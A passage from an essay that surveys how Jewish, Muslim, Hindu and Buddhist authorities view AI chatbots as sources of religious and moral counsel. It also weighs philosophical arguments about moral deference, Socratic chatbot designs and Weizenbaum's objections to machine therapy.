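Jewish organisations differ on what AI may do. Sefaria will not use it to give legal rulings or personal advice. eJewishPhilanthropy's *As AI spreads, Jewish groups grapple with what it means* reports that the educational organisation Aish runs an "AI rabbi", partly because some people prefer to ask anonymously, but tells users to consult a qualified rabbi about real decisions. Outside Orthodoxy, the Conservative movement's law committee approved an opinion in 2019 by Nevins, who summarises it in *Artificial Intelligence*. He concluded that machines may help with momentous decisions, but a human must remain responsible, above all in matters of life and death. The main Reform opinion, CCAR's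 *Artificial Intelligence and Authorship*, is narrower. In it, a committee of American Reform rabbis told a colleague who used AI to compose poems for services that he must disclose this.

### Study partners and toil

Jews traditionally study the Talmud in pairs, and havruta can mean either the practice or the partner. Sefaria illustrates the bond with the Talmud's story of Yohanan, a third-century sage whose partner, Resh Lakish, died. Yohanan's colleagues sent him a brilliant replacement, Elazar ben Pedat, who supported each of Yohanan's statements with a source. Yohanan was disgusted. He said he already knew he was right, whereas Resh Lakish used to raise twenty-four objections, and answering them made the law clearer. His complaint about sycophancy could also be made about chatbots.

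A developer could try to fix that. Zohar Atkins, a rabbi who is building a chatbot for Jewish texts, told Jewish Insider that a "Talmudic AI" might offer counter-arguments by default. Yohanan would presumably have found it a better study partner than Elazar, but he had also lost a friend, and he went about weeping and calling Resh Lakish's name.

*Helpful hand or bad tutor*, in The Jewish Chronicle, reports a public debate in which Rabbi Zarum said of AI, "There is no Shechinah on that screen." The Shechinah is God's presence, which, according to an ancient rabbinic saying, rests between two people who exchange words of Torah. His opponent, Rabbi Harris Bor, recalled that some sages had once condemned writing down the oral law, yet nobody now imagines study without books. The audience sided with Bor by 57 votes to 47. Bor's comparison is a better reply to the fear of new tools than to Zarum's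 objection, since two people can study a book together.

Rabbi Jason (2026) describes JewPT, a free assistant whose maker presents it as a study partner rather than an "AI rabbi". On Zarum's view, this is the bolder claim because the point of having a study partner is their presence, though it seems more modest because a study partner needs no authority. In Jewish Action's *When Rabbis Meet AI*, Jason Weiner, a Los Angeles rabbi, happily calls ChatGPT his newest havruta (study partner). He likes that it is always available to talk through his ideas, but he is reluctant to use it for Torah study because it invents sources.

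Some teachers worry about what the student loses rather than about the missing partner. They value ameilut, or toil, the long effort of working out a text. A leader of the Haredim, the strictest Orthodox Jews, told The Forward, in *The one Jewish value everyone should hold dear*, that he did not want a sermon for his Sabbath table "at the push of a button". He wanted people to open the book and find their own question and answer, because part of the holiness lies in the process itself.

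Koppel, in *Saving Torah Lishma*, reached a similar view after his laboratory built a tool that answered questions of Jewish law. Rabbis disliked it because they wanted sources rather than verdicts, while ordinary users skipped the sources and went straight to the verdict. He is redesigning it to show the range of opinion first and give a conclusion only on request. Hollander, in *Ameilut in the Age of AI*, goes further and asks what toil could mean if finding information took no effort. He suggests that people could still work at being honest about themselves and at finding something new in a text that only they would have seen. Neither proposal helps Anna much at two in the morning, when she is trying to decide about her father rather than studying for its own sake, but both are more relevant to her Thursday group.

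Some Hasidic leaders want no such compromise. Israel National News' *Gur Hasidim prohibit use of artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that senior rabbis of the Gur dynasty had called AI "the evil inclination of our generation" in a letter and had forbidden any dialogue with it, even for work. Aaron Teitelbaum, who leads one of the two branches of the Satmar Hasidim, said that AI users are "descending directly into hell", according to Tikvah (2026). The Yeshiva World reported that rabbis at a meeting in Lakewood, New Jersey, worried particularly about chat services that people can reach from an ordinary home phone, which would bypass the internet restrictions in many Haredi homes. These bans bind only the leaders' own followers, and Orthodox rabbis such as Weiner do not share them.

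### Intention in prayer

Jewish teachers ask a worshipper to pray with kavanah, the intention or attention that makes the words a prayer. Hidabroot's *The Power of Prayer* compares prayer without kavanah to a body without a soul. It adds that a distracted prayer still fulfils the worshipper's duty, except in a few passages where the law requires attention.

In *Praying Via ChatGPT* (2025), a synagogue rabbi describes a video of someone reading a prayer aloud in church, including the chatbot's closing invitation to "modify this prayer". The rabbi does not write new prayers for each service either. He prefers a mostly fixed liturgy because it lets people keep private the part of themselves that changes every day, without forcing those who are not poets to put it into words. On this view, the mistake was thinking that the occasion needed a new text, whereas the usual complaint is about borrowed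 language.

The physician Jonathan Weinkle argues in The Times of Israel's *No Pray-er There* that the Hebrew verb for praying means to interrogate oneself, which a chatbot cannot do. He then challenges his own argument by asking why anyone should prefer a man who recites every word correctly while composing his grocery list, if that man is no more present than the software. He answers that chaplains and doctors had better be more present than that. But a distracted man can still bring his attention back to the words.

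### The mufti and the chain of teachers

A Muslim who is unsure what Islamic law requires can ask a mufti, a scholar qualified to answer, for a fatwa. A fatwa is an opinion and, unlike a court's judgment, does not normally bind the person who asked. Its weight depends on the scholar's standing, which depends on who taught him. Kutty (2025) bases his warning about AI on isnad, the chain of named people through whom a teaching passed down from the Prophet Muhammad. Scholars judge a report by examining each person in the chain. A language model can cite a book, but it has no teacher to name. Kutty permits using AI to find and check information, but not as an authority.

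HadithGPT's makers claimed it answered questions about Islam from the hadiths, reports of what the Prophet said and did. Muslims immediately objected that the project went against Islam's scholarly tradition, that hadiths alone could not answer many of the questions, and that chatbots were inaccurate, according to Johana Bhuiyan, the journalist who moderated the Council on Foreign Relations discussion in 2023. The makers shut the project down.

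Egypt's state fatwa body, Dar Al-Ifta, says in *Using AI applications to obtain fatwas* that AI is permissible in principle, like anything else that serves a lawful purpose, but that Muslims may not rely on it to obtain a fatwa. It objects that AI makes errors and lacks a sound method. It adds that rulings based on custom must change as customs change, which takes a scholar who knows the time, the place and the person. It says that "no current applications" have the flexibility of a qualified scholar, which leaves open the possibility that later ones could. But it also requires a mufti to be a Muslim who answers to God for his conduct, and a more capable program would still not meet that requirement.

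Egypt's Grand Mufti, Nazir ‘Ayyad, applies this to quarrels like Anna's in *Resolving Family Issues*. He observes that a husband may now ask an AI system whether he is right and get an answer in seconds. A chatbot responds to the words of the prompt, he writes, while a scholar must try to understand the person asking, who may need mediation before any ruling. He cites a verse of the Qur'an that tells a couple in serious conflict to appoint one arbiter from each family. This is close to shura, the consultation for which God praises believers in another verse, though ‘Ayyad does not mention it. If Anna and her brother were Muslims, he would probably want somebody to talk to both of them. He has no objection to her using AI to learn the basics and work out what to ask.

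In *Artificial Intelligence*, Farhan (2025), a Jordanian mufti giving his own opinion, notes that a mufti may have a good reason to refuse to answer, which a chatbot rarely does. He also quotes the ninth-century jurist Ahmad ibn Hanbal, who put sincere intention first among the qualities a mufti needs. Muslims learn from a famous hadith that God judges deeds by intention (niyya). Farhan argues that a chatbot cannot be a mufti because it has no intentions. The same principle applies to the person asking, who may want guidance or may want permission for what she has already decided. In a ruling covered by Al-Anbat News' *Jordanian Islamic Authority Warns Against AI-Driven Religious Edicts*, Jordan's Department of Islamic Affairs notes that a mufti asks questions before he answers. Such questions can sometimes show which she wants.

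Governments have been less consistent than these rulings suggest. CSIS's *Chat GPMufti* reports that Egypt announced an AI-enhanced fatwa project in January 2020, and that the United Arab Emirates dropped its "Virtual Ifta'" service within two years. Egypt's project worsened an existing dispute over state interference in the clergy's work. So when a fatwa body insists on human scholars, it is defending its members' position as well as a religious principle. That is no reason to dismiss the principle, but it helps explain why the issue of authority comes up so often. Academic writers tend to look for a partnership between muftis and AI. The review *Fatwā and AI* would keep the mufti physically present and use AI to make him faster and easier to reach.

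### Guru and disciple

Many Hindus believe that a seeker needs a guru to reach moksha, liberation from the cycle of death and rebirth. In the Mundaka Upanishad, an ancient scripture, a seeker must find a teacher who is both learned in the sacred texts and established in the ultimate reality they describe. A chatbot could claim only the first of these qualifications.

This helps to explain why Swami Sarvapriyananda told Anis that AI cannot transmit spirituality. He belongs to the Ramakrishna Order, whose founder, Swami Vivekananda, taught in the 1890s that a soul can receive its spiritual impulse only from another soul, never from books. On that view, an AI system cannot be a guru, however accurate it is, for the same reason that a library cannot. The claim is hard to test, because anyone who felt spiritually awakened by a chatbot could be mistaken.

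Some gurus nevertheless offer their followers software based on their teachings. ABC News' *Need spiritual guidance?* (2026) reports that Jaggi Vasudev, known as Sadhguru, has an app that answers questions from a database of his teachings, and that the self-help teacher Deepak Chopra offers a "Digital Deepak" built from his talks and writings. Because the teacher has approved the product, a follower need not worry much about whose ideas she is getting, though she might still worry that the teacher doesn't know who she is.

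The same report describes a family in Chennai who lost a 27-year-old woman in a car crash. Her mother met a prominent guru, who told her that the death was karma and an opportunity to connect with her inner nature. The dead woman's aunt, Kripa Vaidyanathan, called this cruel. The family turned to ChatGPT and found it easier, because it did not judge them. They have since found a compassionate guru, though his time is limited. The story shows that the bond with a guru cannot be the whole test of good counsel, because the first guru was present in person and made things worse. A defender of gurus can still say that the family wanted a better one all along and eventually found him.

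Vikas Sahu, who built GitaGPT, makes that case more aggressively. He says that many gurus want money and that people in distress may have nobody else. His program answers as Krishna, the god who teaches in the Bhagavad Gita, and he trusts it because he believes Krishna could not give bad advice. This is a poor argument because the program composes new sentences in Krishna's name. Liz Bucar, a professor of religion, objects that a sacred text needs a community to interpret it. She also thinks sexual abuse scandals have led people to see chatbots as less likely than clergy to do wrong. In *OMG! AI’ve Got A Godly Advice*, Coutinho (2026) reports experts' warnings about similar chatbots, but these concern harms, such as loss of privacy and emotional dependence, that a secular chatbot could also cause.

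In the Hindu epic Mahabharata, the archery master Drona refuses to teach a boy called Ekalavya, who makes a clay statue of Drona, practises in front of it and becomes a superb archer. Ekalavya learned through his own devotion and practice, and a disciple who used Sadhguru's app in that spirit might say the same. But Ekalavya could check his progress by seeing whether he hit the target, which a disciple seeking spiritual growth may not be able to do.

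### Spiritual friends and the sangha

Buddhists also prize good company. In an early scripture, the Buddha's attendant Ananda suggests that spiritual friendship is half of the holy life, and the Buddha replies that it is the whole of it. Elsewhere he explains that a good friend has faith, virtue, generosity and wisdom that one can discuss and learn to imitate. Anna can discuss generosity with a chatbot, but she can't learn it from the chatbot's example because she will never see it give anything up.

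Buddhists call the community of practitioners the sangha, a word that can mean only monks and nuns or everyone who practises together. They "take refuge" in it, along with the Buddha and his teaching. The Vietnamese Zen master Thich Nhat Hanh, who died in January 2022, suggested that the next Buddha might be a community rather than an individual. A program that explained the teaching perfectly would supply one of the three refuges, but a Buddhist would still need the sangha.

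On authority, though, early Buddhist texts raise fewer objections to chatbots than Jewish or Islamic law does. The Buddha told a people called the Kalamas not to accept a teaching because it was traditional or scriptural, or because the speaker was their teacher, but to judge it by whether it led to harm or well-being. Good advice from a machine could pass that test. Tensho Goto, a priest at a Kyoto temple that installed a robot preacher in 2019, defended it on similar grounds, saying that Buddhism means following the Buddha's path rather than believing in a god. Zen and Tibetan Buddhists, who trace their teachers' authority through lineages, have more reason to disagree with him. Neither the scriptures nor Thich Nhat Hanh was discussing chatbots, so applying their teachings to Anna is an inference that a Buddhist teacher might dispute.

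### Authority, the person asking and the bond

The fatwa bodies and most of the Orthodox rabbis object mainly that a chatbot's answer lacks authority. A qualified stranger could satisfy them, at least for simpler questions. They want a rabbi to know the questioner partly for the same reason, because he needs the facts of her life to rule correctly. The Beit Halevi used what he knew to get the law right, and sending the money was a separate act.

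Toil, kavanah and niyya concern the state of the person who studies, prays or asks. A person can practise all three alone, and a book of ready-made sermons would threaten them as much as a chatbot would. Havruta, discipleship in Vivekananda's sense and spiritual friendship are relationships between people, so each requires another person, who in a havruta or a friendship may be no wiser than oneself.

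These concerns can conflict. Menachem Penner, who heads an association of Orthodox rabbis, described to Jewish Action a rabbi who must write a talk for a wedding celebration that evening when someone in crisis needs him at the hospital. Penner would have him start the talk with AI, go to the hospital, and check every source later. The Haredi leader who wanted people to open the book themselves would see a loss in using AI this way, and Penner could agree but still put the hospital visit first.

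## The argument that people should do their own moral thinking

The Haredi leader who wanted people to open the book themselves shared a worry with the Adventist committee that quoted Ellen White, and nobody needs to be religious to feel it. Philosophers discuss it as a problem about moral deference, which means accepting a moral judgement because a trusted source gives it, without grasping the reasons. Their work suggests this argument against letting a chatbot do one's moral reflection:

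1. A good life includes understanding why one acts as one does, as well as acting rightly.
2. Accepting a verdict from a trusted source does not give a person that understanding.
3. Someone who delegates moral reflection to a chatbot accepts its verdicts in this way.
4. So she loses something that belongs to a good life, even when the verdict is right.

The argument concludes only that Anna loses something by asking, and she might still be right to ask if she gained more than she lost. It applies to her questions about whether she is being selfish and whether she should apologise first, but not to her question about what the treatment usually achieves, since nobody thinks she should have worked out the medicine for herself. Suppose the chatbot correctly told her that she was not being selfish but should apologise first.

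Whether people use chatbots like this is a factual question, and the title of Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) gives a short answer: *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*. It is harder to explain why deferring would be a loss if the advice is correct.

### Howell's Google Morals

Ten years before ChatGPT appeared, Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, imagined an app called Google Morals that answers moral questions as Google Maps answers questions about streets. Howell relies on Google Maps to get around New York and sees nothing wrong with that, but relying on Google Morals to find out whether he may eat a steak seems to him a bad way to live. He asks why, assuming that moral questions have true answers and that users know the app is reliable, so the risk of a wrong answer cannot explain his unease.

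Some ways of deferring trouble Howell more than others. He has no objection to someone who relies on an expert for the facts behind a moral question, such as whether an animal can suffer. He is a little uneasy about a person who asks her priest whether to lie to her parents about how well they raised her. She already believes in both honesty and honouring her parents, and the priest only weighs them for her. He is most troubled by someone who takes the values themselves from the priest. Anna's question about the apology is like the one about lying, because she already thinks people should apologise when they have hurt someone. If she had asked whether a longer life matters more than a comfortable one and simply adopted the answer, she would have been taking a value from the chatbot.

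Howell rejects several obvious explanations of why moral deference seems wrong. One is that deferring destroys a person's autonomy, but people can freely decide to defer and then freely decide whether to act on what they learn. Another is that moral thinking is everyone's job, so a person who defers is like a surgeon who operates with the textbook open. Howell responds with the example of Gary, who looks up every moral question because he doubts his own judgement. Gary never agreed to be a deep moral thinker and, if that is his job, he wants to resign. A surgeon who felt the same way could resign without complaint from anyone, but people would still think something was wrong with Gary.

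Howell objects that Gary's beliefs are cut off from the rest of his character. A generous person gives money away, believes she should, and feels glad to do it, and each of these supports the others. Someone who learns from an app that she should give may feel nothing, or only the pang of losing the money. Howell compares her to a person who accepts on good authority that Verdi's *Aida* is a great opera but still has no wish to hear it.

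On this account, Anna now knows she should apologise, but she may still be going over her grievances as she types the message to her brother. She deserves some credit for wanting to do the right thing and taking the trouble to find out what it was, a virtue Howell also grants Gary. But her apology does not come from sympathy with her brother, as a good apology usually would.

Howell thinks the fault lies in the person who defers, not in the act, and he does not conclude that Anna should have ignored the advice. He thinks people should often defer when they would otherwise do wrong, and children have to defer. His user of Google Morals may therefore behave better than her neighbours while being less admirable in one respect.

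### Hills and McGrath on acting for reasons

Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, thinks a person who defers to someone else's moral judgement can gain moral knowledge but usually not moral understanding, which she treats as a set of abilities. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow another person's explanation of it and give one in her own words. She can work out from the reasons that the act is wrong, and she can supply the reasons if told only that it is wrong. She can also do both of these in similar cases. Hills compares this to knowing how to ride a bicycle, which people learn mostly by practising and hardly at all by being told.

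If Anna tells her brother she is sorry and he asks what for, a correct verdict from the chatbot will not help her answer if she doesn't understand the reasons for it. Without that understanding, she may be no better prepared a month later, when they disagree about the funeral. Many chatbots would have explained why she should apologise, though. Hills does not object to advice that a person weighs for herself, and Howell would not call it deference if Anna came to see the reasons and believed the verdict because of them. Both arguments apply to someone who skips the explanation, or who reads it but still believes the verdict only because the chatbot gave it.

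Hills also thinks understanding affects how much credit an action deserves. Kant described two shopkeepers who give correct change, one out of duty and the other because honesty is good for business, and held that only the first acts with moral worth. Hills adds a shopkeeper who gives correct change because someone told him it was right. His motives may be good, but he is not responding to the reasons that make it right, so she thinks his action lacks moral worth too.

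Sarah McGrath holds a similar view and is best known for the puzzle behind it. People defer to experts about geography or medicine without embarrassment. If moral questions also have correct answers, and people can learn them the same way they learn anything else, deferring to a moral expert should be just as ordinary. In *Skepticism about Pure Moral Deference* (2026), the abstract of a recent talk, McGrath explains the unease about moral deference by saying that people who defer cannot do the right thing for the reasons that make it right.

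Howell had already objected to this kind of explanation. Suppose two children learn from a priest that lying is wrong. Bobby then tells the truth because the priest said so, but Sally does so because she now knows that lying is wrong. Howell thinks Sally acts for the right reason, even though she learned it from the priest. If he is right, Anna can apologise because she ought to, and it doesn't matter that a chatbot told her. But suppose she ought to apologise because she accused her brother of caring more about his own conscience than about their father's pain. If she doesn't see that this was cruel, she can apologise because it is right and still not be apologising for the cruelty. Her brother would probably notice, and McGrath's account explains why he would mind.

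Other philosophers doubt that there is much to explain. Hills reports Paulina Sliwa's argument that the standard examples are badly chosen. Some feature people who do not know that killing the innocent is wrong, and their ignorance is alarming whether or not they ask anyone. Others concern disputes such as the ethics of eating meat, where no one can tell which adviser to trust. In others, the person asking seems to be dodging responsibility. Anna does not fit neatly into any of these groups, unless she wants the chatbot's verdict to quote at her brother. If it still seems a pity that she defers, Sliwa's argument leaves something unexplained.

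Sliwa's later paper, *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, raises a more damaging objection to Hills. If understanding is a set of abilities to explain and infer, it leaves out what people understand from having lived through something. Howell describes a similar example, Ursula, who reliably does and feels the right thing but cannot explain it. A hospice volunteer like Ursula might understand Anna's position better than a philosopher who passed all of Hills's tests. The first step of the argument is more plausible if "understanding" covers both the volunteer and the philosopher.

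*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* traces the suspicion of moral deference to the oddity of deferring to a peer, someone no better placed to judge than oneself. If that fully explained the suspicion, people should stop feeling uneasy once they had good evidence that a chatbot judged better than they did. But Howell is still uneasy about his imaginary app, which already meets that condition. McGrath also mentions Williamson, who in 2025 dismissed the unease as a local cultural taste for autonomy, better treated by therapy than by theory. Many religious people would partly agree with him, since their traditions praise obedience more than modern philosophers do.

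### Deferring for other people's sake

Anna's father is the person most affected by her decision, though the argument so far has been about her character. This point is central to David Enoch's case in *A defense of moral deference* (2014). According to the abstract posted as *Moral Deference*, people are obliged, other things being equal, to minimise the risk that they will act wrongly. They may therefore be obliged to defer to a moral expert who is less likely to be mistaken than they are, and deferring can even be admirable.

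Suppose that Anna, who has barely slept, would get decisions like this wrong three times in ten, and an adviser only once in ten. Thinking for oneself then looks rather selfish, because by insisting on her own judgement Anna would triple her father's risk, while the benefit, a fuller moral understanding, would go to her.

Enoch's conclusion holds only if Anna has good reason to believe the adviser is more reliable. Howell could stipulate this for his app. Anna might test the chatbot on old quarrels whose rights and wrongs she can now see clearly, and trust it more if it did well. Howell similarly says that people can check an expert on questions they can judge and then rely on that expert for others. But the chatbot would still know only her side of the present quarrel. By the same reasoning, she should go to a hospice nurse or a wise aunt if either were more reliable than the chatbot.

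The case for deferring is also stronger for some of her questions than for others. She has good reason to take the best advice she can get on whether to stop treatment, because a mistake could cause great suffering. If she misjudged who should apologise first, it would probably hurt her pride a little, so she could safely work that out for herself.

Enoch agrees that deferring feels fishy, and explains the feeling by the emotions that usually go with moral judgements. People admire someone who cares about the particular things that make an act right or wrong, such as her father's pain or her brother's fear of giving up too soon. Someone can also care about doing the right thing, whatever it turns out to be. Anna needs only this second kind of concern to defer. People would think less of her if she had no other, but they may still think she should defer. Enoch's defence therefore blocks the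 further conclusion that Anna ought to decide by herself, though it does not refute the numbered argument.

### Judgement as a skill

A more practical argument starts from the observation that people learn to judge well by judging. Vallor (2014), in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age*, compares moral skills with the skills of machinists, whose knowledge lost its economic value when factories automated their work. She fears that new technology could cause moral deskilling, in which people lose the ability to judge and act well through lack of practice. Her examples include automated weapons and social robots. In her later book *The AI Mirror*, which Comment's *Seeing AI Seeing Ourselves* reviews, she writes, "We acquire virtues by doing," and applies the idea of deskilling to automated reasoning that leaves people fewer chances to practise.

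Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, compare the process to losing one's sense of direction by always following GPS. They also ask what happens when the user has no access to the machine. A person who has followed good advice for years without understanding it will be no better at deciding than when she started, and may be worse. The argument from practice is partly about consequences, so it would be much weaker if people could count on having a good chatbot for life. Landes and colleagues reply that moral skills, unlike skill in reading maps, are part of being human and have value in themselves. But this reply depends on the earlier claim that a good life includes understanding, so it will not persuade anyone who doubted that claim.

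The comparison with a trade also fits some decisions better than others. Few people make more than two or three decisions about a dying parent's care, so Anna never had a skill of that kind to lose. A hospital chaplain may have helped with hundreds. Anna does practise more ordinary skills, such as noticing that she has been unfair or finding the nerve to ring someone after four days of silence. She has much more to lose by handing these to a chatbot every week than by consulting it once about her father.

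Vallor does not think decline is inevitable. She says technology could help people gain moral skills, though in 2014 she thought market and cultural forces were not pushing that way. In remarks that New Humanist published, she said AI need not go away but people should use it more selectively. The reviewer for Comment complains that she gives little guidance on how to do this, and doubts that she can say what people are losing without a religious account of what human beings are for. The second objection seems too strong, since an atheist can see why it is bad for people to forget how to apologise.

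Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, argues against Vallor that technology is more likely to cause ethical deskilling by changing what institutions are able to do than by stopping individuals from developing good character. For example, a church might stop training people to sit with grieving families and so lose that skill, even if each member's conscience is as strong as before.

### Kant's pastor

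Immanuel Kant's essay "What is Enlightenment?" (1784) supports these arguments, but it is awkward for religious critics because it also criticizes relying on a pastor. Kant describes immaturity as the inability to use one's own understanding without another person's guidance, and he blames people for it when they lack the courage to think rather than the intelligence. He writes that it is comfortable to have a book that understands for us, a pastor who has a conscience for us and a doctor who decides our diet, and that we need not think as long as we can pay.

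Anna used her chatbot as Kant's book, pastor and doctor within half an hour. Kant's complaint could almost have been about chatbots, but it was about clergy, among others. If Anna loses something by accepting a verdict she does not understand, she also loses it when the verdict comes from her pastor on Thursday. Religions have also asked for deference on a larger scale than any chatbot company has yet attempted. They teach children what is right before the children can judge it, and some claim authority over adults for life. When a pastor warns his congregation against letting a machine think for them, the warning also raises the question of whether they have been letting their church do so.

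Philosophers who object to moral deference generally accept this consequence. Howell used a priest in his examples. Fileva's *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance* rejects the explanations of what is wrong with deference that appeal to understanding, feeling, virtue and autonomy, but she remains wary of it. According to Landes and colleagues, she holds that everyone has a duty to the moral community to use their own judgement, including by questioning priests, parents and philosophers.

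Kant accepted that people can learn from others. He wrote books himself, and he expected a clergyman to teach his church's creed from the pulpit, though he wanted the same man to be free to criticise it in print. He objected to guardians who, in his image, keep adults in a child's walking frame and then warn them of the dangers of walking alone. A religious reply to him therefore has to show that a good pastor does not keep people dependent in this way.

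### Docility and conscience

The best material for such a reply comes from writers who thought hard about obedience. The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas counts docility, or readiness to learn from others, as part of prudence, the virtue of judging well what to do. He argues that because situations vary endlessly and nobody has time to consider them all, everyone needs teaching, above all from older people with experience. Following Aristotle, he advises paying attention to what such people say even when they cannot prove it. He adds that even learned people need docility, because no one is entirely self-sufficient in matters of prudence.

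Docility is only one part of prudence. Aquinas says a prudent person takes counsel, judges what she has found, and then directs herself to act. An adviser can help Anna with the counsel, but she still has to judge and act. On this view, a pastor can make her more prudent by telling her what he has seen at other deathbeds, but not by simply telling her what to do. A person who at first accepts something on trust from a reliable adviser may also come to understand the reasons later, as Hills allows when she objects that Howell is too pessimistic.

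John Henry Newman, the English convert who became a cardinal, faced a charge close to Kant's. In 1874 the former prime minister William Gladstone claimed that converts to Catholicism gave up their moral and mental freedom. Newman replied the next year in an open letter to the Duke of Norfolk. He argued that conscience judges particular acts, whereas the pope teaches infallibly only about general truths, so the pope cannot make that judgement for a Catholic. If he had to propose a religious toast after dinner, he wrote, he would drink "to Conscience first, and to the Pope afterwards". But he thought conscience was easily confused and needed the Church's teaching, and that anyone who meant to disobey the pope should first think seriously, pray and use every available means of reaching a right judgement.

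Many traditions add that a religious teacher must account for his teaching. Anna's pastor should be able to show her the basis for his advice in a text she can read herself, and other pastors may tell him he has misread it. Rabbis publish their reasoning so that colleagues can criticize it, and Muslims can ask who taught a mufti. Others have a chance to catch such a teacher's mistakes, and a believer who trusts him can learn from the arguments between teachers.

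This reply rebuts the charge that religion as such asks people to stop thinking. A church that follows Aquinas and Newman can warn Anna against letting a chatbot act as her conscience, provided it also warns her against letting her pastor do so. The Adventist committee meets that condition, since White's rule covers pastors too.

The argument is much less successful as a defence of all religious practice. An Orthodox Jew who asks for a ruling does not need to grasp the reasons before he obeys. In Exodus, the Israelites accept God's law with words the rabbis read as "we will do, and we will hear", and later teachers praised them for promising to act before they understood. Someone who admires that answer thinks trustful obedience is sometimes better than understanding. He can still object to chatbots because they lack authority, as Mann does, but he should not also complain that their users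 obey without understanding.

The reply also doesn't show that pastors are better than chatbots for this purpose. If situations vary endlessly and no one has time to consider them all, a system trained on an enormous written record of other people's troubles might be useful to consult. Aquinas would presumably answer that elders learned from living, and Leo XIV says that AI has not lived. But that is a difference in the adviser, and if Anna takes her pastor's word without seeing why, she understands no more than if she had taken the chatbot's.

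It is, however, easier to defer to a chatbot than to a pastor. Anna's pastor is asleep at two in the morning, and when she does reach him he may tell her to go home and think. He would lose patience if she asked him to settle every quarrel. A chatbot can give her a verdict on each one within seconds, for little or no money, so a weakness that Kant saw in people who could pay for advice may become a daily habit for people who could not. Clergy therefore have a good reason to be especially worried about chatbots, but the worry is about how often and how habitually people defer, and it also applies to an over-helpful priest.

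### Chatbots that only ask questions

If the trouble comes from accepting verdicts, a developer could build a chatbot that gives none, as Landes and colleagues recommend. They distinguish "authority machines", whose users take the advice at face value, from "inspiration machines", which prompt users to reach their own conclusions. Similarly, a man can tell his friend that it is raining or point to the window. She learns the same fact either way, but if she looks for herself, she doesn't have to rely on his word.

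In 2020, Lara and Deckers compared several designs for AI that helps people with moral decisions. One is a machine that makes moral decisions better than any human being and tells people what to do. Another starts from values the user has chosen and reports what they imply, which leaves her little reason to reconsider them. Lara and Deckers prefer a "Socratic" assistant, which would ask the user why she believes something, point out contradictions, supply relevant facts and show her where a word has more than one meaning, but leave the decision to her.

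Anna's chatbot might then have asked what her father had said he wanted, what her brother feared, or how her brother would describe the quarrel. Cosmos Institute's *Live by the Claude, Die by the Claude* observes that when Adam Smith, Kant and John Rawls asked people to imagine a standpoint beyond their own, people had to do the imagining themselves. A chatbot could leave that work to Anna by asking her how an impartial judge would see her quarrel instead of telling her.

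The numbered argument doesn't apply to a Socratic chatbot, because it gives Anna no verdict to accept. Nor does it apply to every chatbot that gives opinions. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that testimony can give moral understanding when speaker and listener cooperate, so that the listener does more than defer. If Anna argued with a chatbot's opinion until she saw what was right and wrong in it, she could understand as much as if the chatbot had only asked questions. Questions can also imply verdicts. Landes and colleagues note that "are you sure you want to order steak" is barely a question, and "have you thought about how your brother feels?" could influence Anna in much the same way.

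They also see practical difficulties. Users must take the questions seriously enough to think about them, but not so seriously that they look for the answer they think is expected. Thinking about one's own inconsistencies is tiring and sometimes infuriating, and people generally buy software to make life easier. Koppel's users, who only wanted the ruling, would probably have hated a chatbot that refused to give one, and Anna might have hated it too at two in the morning.

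Even a user who likes the questions lets the chatbot do some of her moral thinking. Vallor says that acting well requires "discerning attention to the morally salient features of the given situation", and a chatbot that asks Anna what her father wants has picked out one of those features for her. That may be just what she needs that night, and a good friend would have asked the same thing. If she remembers to ask it herself the next time someone she loves is ill, she has learned something from the chatbot. If she opens the chatbot to find out what to ask, she has given up part of the skill, even though she still makes the decision herself.

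## The argument that counsel must come from a person

The first famous chatbot gave no verdicts and mostly asked questions, so it left its users to do their own thinking. Its inventor, Joseph Weizenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, still came to believe that no computer should do a counsellor's work, even if it did the work well. He was troubled that no person was asking the questions, so better questions would not have reassured him.

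### ELIZA and the people who talked to it

Users of ELIZA typed on a typewriter connected to a shared computer. Weizenbaum explained in *ELIZA* (1966) that the program scanned each sentence for keywords, each with templates for taking a sentence apart and rules for reassembling the pieces. If someone typed "It seems that you hate me", a template picked out "you" and "me" and kept whatever stood between them, and a rule produced "What makes you think I hate you". When the program found no keyword, it printed a stock remark or returned to something the user had typed earlier.

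ELIZA's best-known set of rules imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who often reflects a patient's words back to her. Weizenbaum chose this role because a therapist can pretend to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", she assumes he has a reason for asking. ELIZA's users made the same assumption, which helped them keep a "sense of being heard and understood". Weizenbaum added that this sense may be an illusion in real life too.

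Weizenbaum published the program's rules partly to dispel the illusion that it understood people. But his secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private, as The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I* recounts. Some of his colleagues looked forward to cheap automated therapy. This shocked Weizenbaum, who had thought it obvious that a helper must in some way share the other person's experience of her troubles. The habit of projecting human qualities onto a machine is now called the "Eliza effect", after the program, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World’s First Chatbot Dedicated His Life*.

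### Weizenbaum's case against machine therapy

In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum makes two distinct objections. The first is that people should not give computers tasks that demand wisdom, since "we do not now have any ways of making computers wise" (quoted in The New Republic). That objection would lapse if somebody found a way. He also rejects any use of computers to replace "interpersonal respect, understanding, and love" (quoted in Buchanan's 1976 *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum’s Computer Power and Human Reason*), an objection that would still apply if computers became wise.

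John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, could not see what was wrong with machine psychotherapy if it cured people. Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, replied that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders. He set no limit on how intelligent computers might become, but thought their intelligence would stay alien to some human affairs because they do not grow up as people do. He feared that a patient treated by a machine would come to see himself as an object, and that this view of human beings would be "prohibitively costly to human culture".

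This is still a harm-based critique, although checking whether the patient's symptoms had improved would not reveal the harm. If Anna talked to a chatbot at two in the morning and thought no less of herself or anyone else afterwards, Weizenbaum's reply to McCarthy would give her no reason to regret the conversation.

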